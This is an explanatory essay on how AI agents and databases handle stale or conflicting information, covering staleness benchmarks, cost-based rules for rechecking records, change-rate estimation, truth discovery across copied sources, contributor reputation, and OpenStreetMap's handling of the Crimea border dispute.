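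Some of the benchmark's conflicts are debatable. In one example, a user has got used to living in Portland, Oregon, and later finds a bark scorpion in their boot during a spell of dry heat. The model is meant to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, but they could be on holiday. The scoring makes some allowance for this, because a model answering the direct question only has to recognise that the old information may no longer be valid. But on practical questions, the judge model marks vague answers as failures. In a check of 240 responses, the judge agreed with human graders 96% of the time, and most of its mistakes were rejections of answers that people had accepted.

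Checking an answer before the user sees it can also help. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, point out that ordinary fact-checking looks for false statements in a draft, so it can miss assumptions the draft doesn't state, such as a weekend plan that assumes the user still lives in Seattle. The checkers they tested caught 44% to 100% of stale assumptions when the question was direct or contained the assumption, but only 6% to 38% when the question was open-ended.

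The StateAuditor system therefore starts with a list of what has changed in the user's life and checks whether the draft fits each change. It scored 73.6% on STALE, compared with 68.6% for an earlier version. It used Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, which are much stronger than CUPMEM's model, so the two designs are hard to compare. StateAuditor brought no improvement on a harder set of 120 scenarios.

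### From answers to actions

HoH, TREKBENCH and STALE all found that a model can use old information even when it has been given the current information. TREKBENCH and STALE, the two later studies, tested some of the same models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while HoH tested older ones. Most of these models now have successors that may do better. All three studies scored what the models wrote, so they don't show how an agent would act on the same information.

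An agent can check current conditions before it acts, but these benchmarks don't measure whether it would. Other early evidence is discouraging. In *STT-Arena* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools while their surroundings change, one of the main failures was continuing with a plan after changes had made it outdated. In one case, an agent kept retrying a blocked route instead of checking what had happened. *Experience Rot* (2026) isolates this problem by keeping an agent's stored experience the same, changing the environment, and measuring whether the agent checks before reusing what it learned.

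An agent may retrieve the right information and still not act on it. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) also tested agents that use tools. In 55 episodes, the retrieved memory contained the latest correct value, but the agents acted on it in only 30 of them.

A stale assumption may also be harder to spot in an action than in an answer. When an agent books a van, it may output only a vehicle, a time and a list of roads. The booking doesn't state that the bridge is open, so a supervisor has no false sentence to notice. The checkers that Sun and He tested already struggled with advice that left its assumptions unstated.

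Accuracy scores also treat all mistakes alike. HoH subtracts one point for every wrong answer, whether it concerns the Master of the Horse or the median income of a region in New Zealand. But a delivery company would accept many unnecessary detours to avoid sending one heavy lorry onto a weakened bridge. To judge whether an agent is safe enough, the company would need to know which mistakes the agent makes, as well as how many.

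The benchmarks also test one model at a time, while a company's agents may share their notes. *TRACE* (2026) adapts 200 scenarios from STALE to a group of agents. One agent learns the old fact and leaves, the others carry on through the later conversations, and the first then returns to answer the questions. It has to work out which of its memories went out of date while it was away.

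## When should an agent check a record before acting on it?

Agents in the tests described above often acted on old information without looking for anything newer. Checking every record would be wasteful, though, since each check takes time or money and most records are still correct. An agent can decide which records to check by estimating how likely each one is to be stale and how much it would lose by acting on a stale one.

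### The basic rule

Suppose that a fact changes r times a year on average, and that someone last verified the record t years ago. Divide those t years into n short periods. The chance of a change in any one period is about rt/n, so the chance that the fact survives all of them is about (1 − rt/n)ⁿ. As the periods get shorter, this approaches e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. The chance that the fact has changed since the last verification is therefore:

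P = 1 − e^(−rt)

Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, use the same formula for a search engine's copies of web pages. An agent also has to consider what happens if it acts on a stale record. If L is the loss from a wrong action and C is the cost of a check, the agent should check when:

P × L > C

Suppose the delivery company's map lists a bridge as open, and someone last verified this three years ago. If such bridges close for good about once in ten years (r = 0.1), the chance that this one has closed is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26%. If sending a van to a closed bridge costs $100 more than routing it another way from the start, the expected loss from not checking is $26. A phone call to the county costs $5, so the agent should call.

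For a more recent record, the call might not be worth it. The two sides of the rule are equal when P is 5%, which happens at an age of:

t = −ln(1 − C/L) / r = −ln(0.95) / 0.1 = 0.51 years

The break-even age is therefore about six months. It should run from the verification date, not the date of the last edit.

One check can also cover many trips. If 50 vans are due to cross the bridge, a closure would cost the company $5,000, so the phone call becomes worthwhile after less than four days.

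### What the rule assumes

The formula assumes that the rate of change is constant, so a fact is equally likely to change in any month. Cho and Garcia-Molina tested this on about 720,000 pages from 270 popular websites, which their software visited daily for four months in 1999. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely matched what a constant rate predicts. They could not test it on pages that changed several times a day, or on pages that, like bridges, changed less than once in four months. The rate for bridges can also vary, because engineers schedule repairs and a flood can close every bridge on a river at once. An agent that knows about planned works or a flood should use a higher rate for the affected bridges.

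The formula also assumes that changes don't reverse. This is reasonable for a demolished bridge or a building that has become a school, but most closed bridges reopen. Suppose the bridge still closes once in ten years on average, but each closure lasts about six months. The chance that it is closed today then levels off just below 5% as the record ages. The expected loss never reaches $5, so the phone call is never worthwhile for a single van. An agent that ignored reopenings would put the risk for a three-year-old record at 26%, more than five times the correct figure.

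The third assumption is that a check always gives the right answer. The effect of an imperfect check depends on how much is at stake.

### Large losses and unreliable checks

With the same closure rate and the same $5 check, the break-even age changes a great deal with the loss:

| Loss from a wrong action | Age at which a check becomes worthwhile |
|---|---|
| $10 | 6.9 years |
| $100 | 6 months |
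| $1,000 | 18 days |
| $10,000 | 2 days |
| $1,000,000 | 26 minutes |

When acting on a wrong record could cause a very large loss, for example by sending a heavy lorry onto a weakened bridge, the agent should in practice check before every trip. The exact rate of closures hardly matters, because even if they were ten times rarer, a record would be too old to trust after a few hours.

But an unreliable check may not make the trip safe enough. Lambert and Hays (2021), in *Trust, but Verify*, tested software that compares a self-driving car's view of the road with its stored map. The best version correctly identified 67% of the scenes where the road had changed and 78% of those where it had not. Suppose the delivery company had a check with those error rates, still costing $5, and that an unnecessary detour cost $30. Checking is then worthwhile when:

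0.67 × P × 100 > 5 + 0.22 × (1 − P) × 30

The left side is the loss the check prevents. The right side is the loss from running the check plus the expected loss from false alarms. The break-even age rises from about six months to 1.7 years, so a worse check is worth running only on older records.

For the three-year-old record, a "still open" result would lower the chance of a closure only from 26% to 13%. That risk might be acceptable for a van with $100 at stake, but a lorry with $10,000 at stake would still face an expected loss of about $1,290, far more than the price of a detour. The lorry should take the detour whatever the check finds, so paying for the check is pointless. It could cross only after a much more reliable check, such as confirmation from the county's engineers.

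### Where change rates come from

The rule needs a change rate, and counting observed changes tends to underestimate it. *Crawling the Web* (Cho, 2001) gives the example of a crawler, a program that collects pages for a search engine. The crawler visits a page once a day for ten days and finds it changed since the previous visit six times. Dividing six by ten gives 0.6 changes a day, which may be too low because the crawler counts several changes between two visits as one.

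More visits at the same interval don't improve the estimate of how often a page changes, because the crawler keeps missing the same fraction of changes. If a page changes weekly and the crawler visits every two weeks, the simple estimate is 57% too low on average. To keep this error under 10%, the crawler would have to visit about five times as often as the page changes.

Cho's solution is to count the visits that found no change. If the page changes r times per visit on average, the chance of finding it unchanged is e^(−r), as in the basic rule. Suppose 70 visits out of 100 find no change. Then e^(−r) is about 0.7, and r is −ln(0.7), or 0.36, compared with the obvious estimate of 0.30. A crawler that found a change on every visit would get an infinite rate this way, so Cho adds a half to both counts:

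r = −ln((unchanged visits + 0.5) / (all visits + 0.5))

For the page with six changes in ten visits, this gives about 0.8 changes a day. This estimate gets closer to the true rate as the number of visits grows, unlike the obvious one. The best interval between visits is about one and a half times the average gap between changes. An agent that made ten daily visits to a page that changes weekly would see so few changes that its estimate would be little better than a guess.

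A single bridge changes too rarely for this, so a company would have to combine records of the same type. In the Málaga shop survey, for example, 57% of places were the same after five years, which gives a rate of −ln(0.57)/5, or about 0.11 changes per place per year. Dividing the 43% that had changed by five gives only 0.086, because it counts places that changed more than once as a single change.

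Combining records hides differences between them. The Málaga clothes shops changed at a rate of 0.22 a year, which would halve the break-even age. All 15 healthcare businesses were still there, so both methods give them a rate of zero, and an agent using that rate would never check one again. But with so few businesses, the true closure rate could easily be as high as 4% a year. Using 4% would be safer when the loss is large.

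Cho's correction assumes that a visitor can tell whether anything has changed since the last visit, which may not be true for bridges. A web page usually looks different after an edit, but a bridge that closed in March and reopened in June looks the same every January. Annual visits would miss that closure, and the formula would not correct for it.

### Which records to check when there isn't time for all of them

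The basic rule treats each record separately, but a company that keeps its own copy of a map may have to divide a fixed number of checks among thousands of records. Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that checking every record equally often always keeps more of the copy up to date than the natural choice of checking each record in proportion to how often it changes.

They explain why with an example of two pages, one that changes nine times a day and one that changes once. If the crawler can make only one visit a day, visiting the slower page will keep its copy correct for nine times as long on average. The faster page will probably change again within an hour or two.

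The best schedule can therefore skip the fastest-changing pages. If five pages change one, two, three, four and five times a day, and five visits a day are available in total, the best schedule is 1.15, 1.36, 1.35, 1.14 and 0 visits a day, respectively.

An agent should look up a fact when it needs it if the fact changes too quickly for a stored copy to keep up. AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP03 Ground agent cognition in real information*, a guide for developers, recommends this for prices, stock levels and system status. A delivery agent, for example, knows which bridge it is about to use and can check the bridge's status just before sending the van. A search engine doesn't know which page a search will bring up next, so if all its pages count equally, it can reasonably stop refreshing one that changes too quickly.

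### When a fact held and when someone recorded it

The age used in the basic rule is only as reliable as the dates it is calculated from, and one date per record is often not enough. Suppose the county closes the bridge on 11 May, the agent sends a van on 12 May, and the closure reaches the company's database on 14 May. If the database stores only the date of the closure, the agent will later appear to have ignored a closed bridge. If only the date of the entry is stored, the bridge will appear to have been open when the van set out.

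Bitemporal databases solve this by storing both the period when a fact was true in the world and the period when the database contained it. The verification date is separate from both periods. If the county later reports that the bridge actually closed on 10 May, the database adds a corrected entry and keeps the old one. The company can then find out whether the bridge was open on 12 May and what the agent could have known that day.

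Storing the first period also gives a record an end date, if one is known. Ahmed and colleagues showed in tests on outdated advice how much a stated end date can help a language model.

Which version of a fact is the latest can also depend on which kind of date is used. *StaleBench* tests this using real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete plays for. A program receives statements of these facts one at a time and must later find the current one. The results below are for 468 test facts.

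Two of the methods relied on different information, one on the dates attached to statements and the other on the order in which statements arrived. The first kept every statement and, of the two closest matches to a question, put the one with the later date first. It ranked a current statement first for 92.5% of questions. The second replaced an old statement whenever a new one about the same fact arrived, and scored 97.2%. Shuffling the dates reduced the first method's score to 48.4%, and delivering the statements in the wrong order reduced the second's to 47.2%. Neither change affected the other method.

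Late reports are a more realistic case. A driver might note on Monday that the bridge is open but not upload the note until Thursday, after the company has recorded Wednesday's closure. Under last write wins, the older observation replaces the newer one. In *StaleBench*, when this happened to a quarter of the facts, the replacement method's score fell from 97.2% to 72.9%. Replacing a statement only if the new one has a later date restored the score to 97.2%. But this version needs accurate dates, and its score fell to 48.8% when they were shuffled.

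### What it costs to remove old versions

Putting the current record first may not be enough if the old one is still among the results. *StaleBench* measures this by giving a language model the top five results for each question. The table shows how a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model answered with and without dates on the statements.

| Method | Current statement ranked first | Right answers without dates | Right answers with dates | Statements stored |
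|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything, rank by similarity | 46.4% | 55.8% | 95.9% | 995 |
| Keep everything, put the newer of the top two first | 92.5% | 32.9% | 95.7% | 995 |
| Keep everything, match the name in the question, newest first | 98.9% | 32.7% | 98.3% | 995 |
| Same matching, but replace old versions | 98.9% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 464 |

The last two methods returned the same first result for every question, so the gap of 65.6 points comes entirely from the other four results. A second model, GLM-4.6, had a smaller gap of 29.5 points. Showing the dates is the easiest remedy, and it almost closed the gap for both models. However, the statements were simple sentences with accurate years, and tests by Hu and colleagues showed that wrong dates easily mislead models.

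Replacing old versions is harder, because the program must detect when two statements describe the same fact. Exact matching worked well when every statement used a person's full name, but when later statements used short forms, such as a surname, it ranked a current statement first for only 16.9% of questions. Giving the program a list of alternative names raised this to 77.6%, and also using the list to interpret the questions raised it to 91.2%. A language model deciding without such a list scored 45.9% and needed 994 calls to process 995 statements.

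For maps, this is a good reason to use permanent identifiers like Overture's, which let a program match a new notice to the right bridge even if the notice's author used a local nickname for it.

Replacing a record also destroys evidence. If the program wrongly decides that two bridges are the same, it deletes a correct record. It could instead keep the old version and mark it as no longer valid. In *StaleBench*, with good matching, this was just as accurate as replacement but took about twice the storage.

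Marking a statement as outdated helps only if the search program uses the mark. Graphiti, a memory system that developers already use, marked 157 of 179 outdated statements as invalid, but its default search didn't use the marks and ranked a current statement first for only 34.7% of questions. When the researcher changed the search to use them, the figure rose to 83.3%. The test covered only 150 facts, but the problem resembles the bypassed warnings reported before the Minab strike.

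### Expiry dates and change notifications

A record can carry an expiry date, after which the agent must check it again. A sensible expiry date is when the record reaches its break-even age. AWS similarly recommends tracking when each document entered the system and flagging any that exceed an age limit. This needs no cooperation from whoever maintains the original, but the entry date, like an edit date, can mislead. If someone loads a three-year-old bridge survey today, the system will treat it as new.

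A single age limit for all records would also be a poor choice, because the break-even age depends on how fast a fact changes and how much is at stake. An agent should normally check an expired record rather than delete it, since 95% of the bridge records in the example would still be correct at the six-month break-even age.

AWS also suggests that when an agent's search fails, it should continue with information from its model's training and tell the user that this information may be out of date. That works for answering a question, but an agent about to send out a lorry should wait or choose another route.

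With change notifications, whoever maintains the original record sends a message when it changes. AWS describes updates that start automatically when a source document changes. Notifications can arrive within seconds and avoid repeated checks of records that haven't changed, so they suit facts that change at unpredictable times.

A missing notification looks the same as no change, as happened when OpenStreetMap's change files stopped in 2025. Regular messages confirming that nothing has changed would reveal a broken feed, but not an unreported barrier or the kind of implied change that the STALE benchmark tests.

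Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, measured how often agents gave stale answers when notifications were missed. The agents answered questions from stored results while the facts behind those results changed. When every relevant change triggered a notification, the agents gave no stale answers. When only 80% of changes did, an agent that relied on notifications alone gave 125 stale answers per 10,000 questions. It gave 325 when half did and 810 when none did.

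A second version of the agent also watched for results that had started to fail. It gave 13, 28 and 66 stale answers per 10,000 in the same three conditions. Combining this with notifications therefore worked much better than notifications alone, provided the agent could recognise a failure.

### How many failures should retire a stored shortcut?

The stored results in that study were shortcuts. An agent works through a problem once, saves the result and reuses it to avoid repeating the steps. A delivery agent might save the best route from the depot to a regular customer. If a bridge on the route closes, the agent will keep using the route until something makes it stop.

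Many memory systems count votes to decide when to check a record. ExpeL gives a new piece of advice a score of 2, adds one when it helps, subtracts one when it doesn't, and deletes it when the score reaches zero. ACE counts helpful and harmful uses, and flags an item once its harmful uses equal or outnumber its helpful ones. Zhou and colleagues show that counting votes can fail badly when a change makes a shortcut worse but not useless.

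Suppose a saved route used to work 95% of the time and now works 75%, perhaps because the bridge closes on some days. It still succeeds three times as often as it fails, so its score keeps rising. The chance that the agent never retires the route is at least 50% with ACE's rule and 89% with ExpeL's.

A better rule gives each result a weight that reflects how strongly it points to a change. A failure is five times as likely if the route has gone stale (25% against 5%). A success is only slightly less likely (75% against 95%), so it is weak evidence that the route is still good. The correct ratio of the weights is:

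ln(0.25 / 0.05) / ln(0.95 / 0.75) = 1.61 / 0.24 ≈ 7

One failure should therefore count as much as about seven successes. The agent keeps a suspicion score that rises by seven after a failure and falls by one after a success. The score never falls below zero, so a long run of past successes cannot protect a route that has started to fail. The agent retires the route when the score passes a set limit. If that limit would wrongly retire a good route only about once in 160,000 uses, the agent detects that a route has started to fail after an average of 41 uses, including about ten failures. Weighting failures and successes equally takes nearly six times as long, even if the score still cannot fall below zero.

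The ratio of seven applies only to this example. Under the same formula, a single failure is enough to retire a shortcut that never failed while its facts were current. Most outdated shortcuts in the study's programming tasks fit this description. The shortcuts in those tasks were saved programs that had passed their tests.

The main experiment used five small open models, 300 types of question and a database that the researchers kept editing. They tracked 156 shortcuts that went stale. About half were still in use at the end under vote-counting rules modelled on ExpeL and ACE, compared with 2% under the weighted rule. Each stale shortcut led to about 1,350 wrong answers under the vote-counting rules and 39 under the weighted one. The researchers used simplified versions of ExpeL and ACE, with one vote per checked answer, so the results apply more to the counting rules than to the complete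 systems.

Caution can also reduce accuracy. In a test based on real changes to Wikidata from 1992 to 2016, most of which were small, the vote-counting rules gave more stale answers than a stricter method but were 3.5 percentage points more accurate overall. The stricter method tested each shortcut for longer before using it, and working through the problem again often gave a worse answer than a slightly outdated shortcut would have.

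The method also needs a reliable way to tell whether an action succeeded. A delivery agent finds out that its map is wrong when a van can't cross a bridge listed as open. But if the map wrongly lists a bridge as closed, the agent will route every van around it and never learn that it has reopened. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by checking a random 10% of uses, including some where the agent was not relying on the shortcut. A delivery company could likewise ask a driver now and then to check a bridge that its other vans avoid.

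### Comparing the map with the road

Many self-driving cars use detailed maps of lanes and crossings, and they need to detect when the road no longer matches the map. They can check this directly with their cameras and laser scanners as they drive.

Lambert and Hays built the first public dataset of real changes for this task. It has 1,043 recordings from six US cities, averaging about 54 seconds each, and over 200 of the recordings include a place where the map was out of date. They also divided each city into 30-metre squares to measure how often changes occurred. Over five months, lanes or pedestrian crossings changed in about 7 of every 1,000 squares in Pittsburgh, compared with 0.7 in Palo Alto. The break-even age for the same kind of record could therefore be ten times as long in one city as in another.

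Because real changes are rare, the researchers trained their software on artificial ones, for example by deleting a crossing from the map. The software averaged 84% accuracy on artificial changes but only 72% on real ones, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers concluded that it was not yet accurate enough to use in a car.

False alarms would be the main difficulty. The researchers estimate that a car has about a 1 in 18,000 chance of meeting a changed lane or crossing in any given square, so 100,000 squares would include five or six real changes. If the software judged each square once, with the error rates from the test, it would catch about four of those changes and raise about 22,000 false alarms. Combining reports from many cars would reduce the false alarms, but only if the cars didn't all make the same mistakes.

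Training on artificial outdated maps leaves software poorly prepared for real ones, so *ArgoTweak* (Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt, 2025) pairs outdated maps with current maps and sensor data. *RTMap* (2025) describes a system in which cars detect changes as they drive and pool what they find to update a shared map.

*SceneEdited* (2025) points out that detecting a difference doesn't provide the correction. Cameras may show that a road has changed without giving its new shape precisely enough to redraw the map. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes cars that instead build their maps from their sensors as they go. That reduces the need for a stored map, but Lambert and Hays note that such a car cannot map anything hidden from view. The 2025 paper still calls reliable detection of every local change an open problem.

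The Lambert and Hays dataset also leaves out temporary changes such as roadworks and barricades, on the grounds that a car should recognise cones and barriers as objects in front of it. These changes matter most to a delivery company. A van's cameras could stop it from driving through a barrier, but by then it would already be at the bridge. The observation would save only the vans behind it a wasted trip.

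## How should an agent weigh conflicting edits and sources?

An agent that can't inspect a bridge has to rely on other people's reports, which may disagree. Suppose the delivery company's agent finds three map edits that mark a bridge as open and a survey by someone who went there and found it closed. The agent could believe the newest report, the majority, the contributor with the best record or the report with the best evidence, or it could keep both answers. These rules can give different results.

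### The newest report or the majority?

Last write wins is the simplest rule, because it needs only the order of the edits, and it suits facts that change. Its faults are familiar from earlier sections: the latest edit may be a vandal's, or an old observation that arrived late. (The next section covers agents that write to a record at the same moment.)

One person can't overturn a majority so easily. If sources report independently, are equally accurate and are not too unreliable, each extra vote for an answer makes it more likely to be true. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, prove this, but they also give an example of how voting fails. Five websites list the employers of five researchers:

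- Site A is right about all five.
- Site B is right about three.
- Site C is right about two.
- Site D copies everything from site C.
- Site E copies site C too, and adds a mistake of its own.

A vote among the five sites gives the wrong employer for three of the researchers, because site C's mistake about each of them gets three votes.

### Giving accurate sources more weight

A better rule gives more weight to sources that are usually right. Dong and colleagues calculate the weight of a report as:

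nA / (1 − A)

Here A is the share of the source's reports that are true, and n is the number of possible wrong answers. To find how likely an answer is, the agent multiplies the weights of the reports that support it, then divides that product by the sum of the products for all the answers.

A bridge is either open or closed, so n is 1. Suppose that each of the three edits is 70% reliable, the survey is 90% reliable, and the agent had no reason beforehand to expect either answer. If the edits are independent, the weight for "open" is (0.7 / 0.3)³, or 12.7. The weight for "closed" is 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. The chance that the bridge is open is therefore:

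12.7 / (12.7 + 9) = 59%

If two of the mappers merely copied the first, there is only one real report that the bridge is open, with a weight of 2.33. The chance then falls to:

2.33 / (2.33 + 9) = 21%

A majority vote would be three to one for "open" in both cases.

Prior odds of 50% are rarely realistic. In the previous section's example, a three-year-old record that a bridge was open had a 74% chance of still being correct. Starting from 74% instead of 50% raises the two results to 80% and 43%.

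A single reliability figure is also crude, because people make some mistakes more often than others. A mapper at home may miss a barrier, but someone standing at the bridge is unlikely to report one that isn't there. If surveyors notice 90% of closures and wrongly report a closure at only 1% of open bridges, the survey's weight is 90 instead of 9. Even against three independent edits, that would leave only a 12% chance that the bridge is open, again assuming even prior odds.

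### Estimating accuracy without knowing the truth

An agent often doesn't know how accurate its sources are. To judge their accuracy, it would need to know which of their reports are true, which is what it was using the sources to find out. Truth discovery methods estimate both together. *Truth discovery with multiple conflicting information providers on the web* (2007) introduced an early one, TruthFinder, which treats a website as trustworthy if it provides many true facts, and a fact as likely to be true if many trustworthy websites provide it.

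That definition is circular, so the program starts with a guess and improves it. The version by Dong and colleagues, which also allows for copying, works as follows:

1. Assume that all sources are equally accurate.
2. Estimate which sources copy from which.
3. Calculate how likely each answer is, giving less weight to probable copies.
4. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of its answers.
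5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the accuracy figures settle.

The program has to look for copying from the start. Otherwise, a widely copied source can win the first round of voting, and its mistakes will then look like truths that several sources found independently.

Dong and colleagues tested this on 24,364 listings of computer-science books from 877 online bookstores. The stores often disagreed about who had written a book, with an average of four different author lists per title. The researchers checked the results against the covers of 100 books.

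| Method | Books with the right authors |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% |
| Weight stores by accuracy | 79% |
| Discount copies | 83% |
| Weight by accuracy and discount copies | 87% |
| The same, and treat similar author lists as partial agreement | 89% |

Giving less weight to copied information helped more than weighting stores by their accuracy. A store's size and popularity were poor guides to its reliability, since a vote among the ten most-copied stores alone was right for only 58% of the books.

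The books had 19 listings each on average, but a bridge may have only two or three reports. In *Reputation Systems for Open Collaboration*, Adler, de Alfaro and colleagues (2010) simulated how the number of reports affects Crowdsensus, a truth-discovery system they developed for business listings on Google Maps. With ten reports per fact, Crowdsensus chose the wrong answer 2.8% of the time, compared with 7.9% for a method that ignored users' track records. With five reports per fact, the error rates rose to 12.6% and 22%. The simulated users made their mistakes independently, which real users often don't.

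Conflicting reports are even harder to weigh when an event is new. Ba, Berti-Equille and colleagues, who built a truth-discovery tool called VERA, point out that very few people can report what is happening at the start of a crisis, and that nobody may know how reliable they are. They add that no single method works best in every case. An agent reading the first report of a closed bridge often has just as little evidence, so it can't wait for a pattern to emerge.

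### How to detect copying

Shared mistakes are much better evidence of copying than agreement alone. Accurate sources will agree on the truth without copying, but there are usually many ways to be wrong, so two independent sources seldom make the same mistake.

In the example of the researchers' employers, sites A and B agree about three people but share no mistakes, and Dong and colleagues calculate a 92% chance that they are independent. Sites C and D share three mistakes, and under the same assumptions the formula gives a chance below 0.1%.

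Sources may also copy only part of their data. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) proposes comparing a source's accuracy on the facts it shares with another source to its accuracy on the rest of its facts. A large difference suggests that it copied the shared part. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes harder cases, such as several sources copying from one original, or a chain of sources each copying from the one before.

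Shared mistakes are much weaker evidence of copying when the question is whether a bridge is open, because there is only one possible wrong answer. Suppose two sources are each right 70% of the time, and one copies 80% of its data from the other. If a question has 100 possible wrong answers, a shared mistake is about 270 times as likely with copying as without it. For a yes-or-no question, it is only about three times as likely. An agent would do better to compare details that can vary more, such as a misspelled bridge name, an unusual phrase or a wrong reopening date.

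People can also repeat a mistake without copying each other. If three mappers trace the same old aerial photograph, they will all miss a barrier that went up later. Adler and colleagues had this problem with Google Maps. There are only a few ways to learn a restaurant's phone number, such as asking there or reading it on a coupon, so 100 users who submit the same number are not 100 independent sources. Their standard statistical method performed poorly for this reason, so they developed others. An agent should therefore count the separate observations behind the reports, which requires each report to include its source.

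### Can an agent rely on a contributor's record?

The history of a shared knowledge base can show whose edits usually last. *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia* (Adler and de Alfaro, 2007) raises Wikipedia authors' reputation when later authors keep their edits and lowers it when their edits are soon undone. The effect is larger if the later author has a high reputation. Nobody rates anyone directly, so anyone who wants to lower a rival's score has to revert the rival's edits, and loses reputation if others then restore them.

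WikiTrust, a later system by the same researchers and their colleagues, measures the quality of an edit by comparing three versions of a page:

q = (d(a, c) − d(b, c)) / d(a, b)

Here a is an earlier version, b is the version after the edit, and c is a later one. The function d measures how much two versions differ, based on the words added, removed, replaced or moved. The result is 1 if c keeps the whole edit and −1 if c reverses it completely.

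These scores predict the quality of an author's future edits. On French Wikipedia up to July 2006, other authors soon undid 5.7% of all edits by registered users, but 23.9% of edits by low-reputation users. Still, most edits by low-reputation users survived, and these users made only about a third of the edits that others soon undid. Counting an author's past edits predicted quality nearly as well, but a score based on that count would reward people for making many tiny changes.

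Such a system mainly hurts newcomers. If new accounts started with a better score than known vandals, the vandals would just register again, so WikiTrust starts everyone near zero. In its tests on six Wikipedias, later editors reverted only 43% to 58% of the material from low-reputation authors. An agent that ignored such authors would lose a lot of good information, perhaps including the only report of a closed bridge.

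People can also build a reputation in order to abuse it. Under WikiTrust's original design, someone could vandalize a page from a disposable account, repair it from their main account and gain reputation for the repair. The researchers fixed this before releasing the system. They also stopped any one user from repeatedly raising the score of the same text, in case a trusted editor turned malicious.

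Those measures don't stop someone who does honest work for months and then makes one false edit. Suppose that 99% of an account's edits have been correct, and its owner now falsely marks the bridge as open. With the earlier formula and even prior odds, the agent would calculate a 92% chance that the bridge is open, even though a 90% reliable survey found it closed. An agent can reduce this risk by capping any one account's weight, or by asking for a second observation when a mistake would be serious.

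On a shared map, someone may correctly mark a bridge as closed for a month, and another mapper will remove the tag when the bridge reopens. A scoring system that treats every removal as a correction would penalize the first mapper for an accurate edit. And if nobody checks a quiet rural road, a mapper who makes an error there will seem reliable.

OpenStreetMap has no standard reputation score. *Establishing Trust in Crowdsourced Data* (Gheyas, Asghar and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to create one. Some methods score mappers by the length and variety of their editing history, and others by how little other people change their work. The paper describes a feedback loop on crowdsourcing platforms, in which high scores give people more influence over the final data, and a risk of bias on Wikipedia from the concentration of power among veteran editors. It nevertheless recommends public scores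 for OpenStreetMap, to encourage careful work and help users judge the data. Public scores would also show attackers which accounts are worth taking over.

### What is the evidence for each report?

A new editor who provides a photograph of a barrier and the date it was taken has better evidence than a veteran editor who gives no source. The OpenStreetMap Foundation's policy, *Information for officials and diplomats of countries and entities with disputed territories* (2013), likewise favours information collected on the spot. An agent can often examine such evidence itself, whereas a reputation score only measures how an editor's earlier edits turned out.

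But a source label can be false, and a photograph can be old or show another bridge. The type of evidence also has to suit the question, since an aerial image rarely shows whether a road was open this morning. If the company has checked enough past reports, it can calculate how often each type of evidence was right about closures and use those figures as the accuracies in the formula.

The evidence may also show that two reports don't conflict. A driver who crossed the bridge on Monday and a county notice that closed it on Tuesday can both be right. So can one mapper who marks it closed to lorries and another who marks it open to cars. Crowdsensus similarly handled each type of information separately, because two slightly different map positions for a shop may count as agreement, but two different phone numbers usually don't.

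### Keeping both versions

An agent can store conflicting claims, each with its author, date and evidence, and decide what to do about the conflict only when it needs the information. If it later learns, for example, that two of three edits were copies, it can weigh the claims again.

An agent that keeps both claims on file can compare the costs of its options. The table uses the costs from the previous section: $100 for sending a van to a closed bridge, $30 for an unnecessary detour and $5 for a call to the county. It assumes the county gives the right answer.

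| Option | Expected cost if the bridge is 59% likely to be open | Expected cost if it is 21% likely to be open |
|---|---|---|
| Send the van across | $41 | $79 |
| Take the detour | $18 | $6 |
| Call the county first | $5 | $5 |

The agent should phone whether or not the edits were copies, so it doesn't need to settle that question. If nobody answers, it should take the detour.

Storing both versions also has a drawback, because every program that reads the record must be able to handle two answers. OpenStreetMap's contributors record disputed borders this way. A tag called "claimed_by" lists who claims a territory, "disputed_by" lists who objects, and "recognised_by" lists who accepts the claim. According to OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Key:claimed_by*, the community rejected the formal proposal that included "claimed_by", but mappers use the tag anyway and some map software supports it. Software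 that doesn't read these tags will show one version of the border and no sign of a dispute.

### Crimea and disputes with no single answer

Visiting a bridge can settle a factual dispute about it, but a visit can't settle a dispute over status, such as which country a place belongs to. People on both sides may already agree on everything a visitor could see.

Russia occupied and annexed Crimea in 2014, and the UN General Assembly affirmed in Resolution 68/262 that Crimea was part of Ukraine. OpenStreetMap normally settles such disputes with its on-the-ground rule, mapping what exists in a place regardless of what anyone thinks should exist. Under its 2013 policy on national borders, mappers record the version that is most widely recognised internationally and best fits realities on the ground, which generally means physical control. These two criteria conflict in Crimea, which is widely recognised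 as Ukrainian but controlled by Russia.

In June 2014, OpenStreetMap's Data Working Group decided that Crimea would stay in both Ukraine and Russia on the map for the time being, and that mappers should mark it as disputed. The OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Statement by the DWG on edit conflicts in Crimea* (2014) acknowledged that this was not a good long-term solution and might cause problems for users of the data. The Foundation's *Working Group Minutes/DWG 2018-11-14 Crimea* (2018) record the group's November decision to place Crimea only in Russia instead, for as long as Russia controlled it, without taking a position on whether that control was legal.

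Ukrainian mappers appealed, and the foundation's board cancelled the new decision on 10 December, according to OpenStreetMap Ukraine's *The Board of OpenStreetMap Foundation cancels the Data Working Group's decision* (2018). The 2014 compromise still applies, so the map shows a national border on each side of Crimea, one where it joins mainland Ukraine and one at the strait between it and Russia.

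Supporters of the on-the-ground rule can argue that it treats every dispute alike and spares volunteers from judging international law. Its critics can reply that recording control as the border rewards whoever takes territory by force. In *DWG policy on Crimea*, a mailing-list discussion from October 2018, one mapper preferred overlapping borders because some countries ban political maps that contradict the government's position, so a mapmaker always has to consider who the map is for.

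OpenStreetMap doesn't treat all territorial disputes the same way. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Disputed territories* lists the Paracel Islands under China, which controls them, but Abkhazia and South Ossetia under Georgia, which does not control them. It places the summit of Mont Blanc in both France and Italy. According to the page, the rule of mapping what is on the ground becomes less useful during an active conflict, when both sides have a presence there and are trying to change the situation. An agent therefore can't assume that a border on the map always shows who controls the territory.

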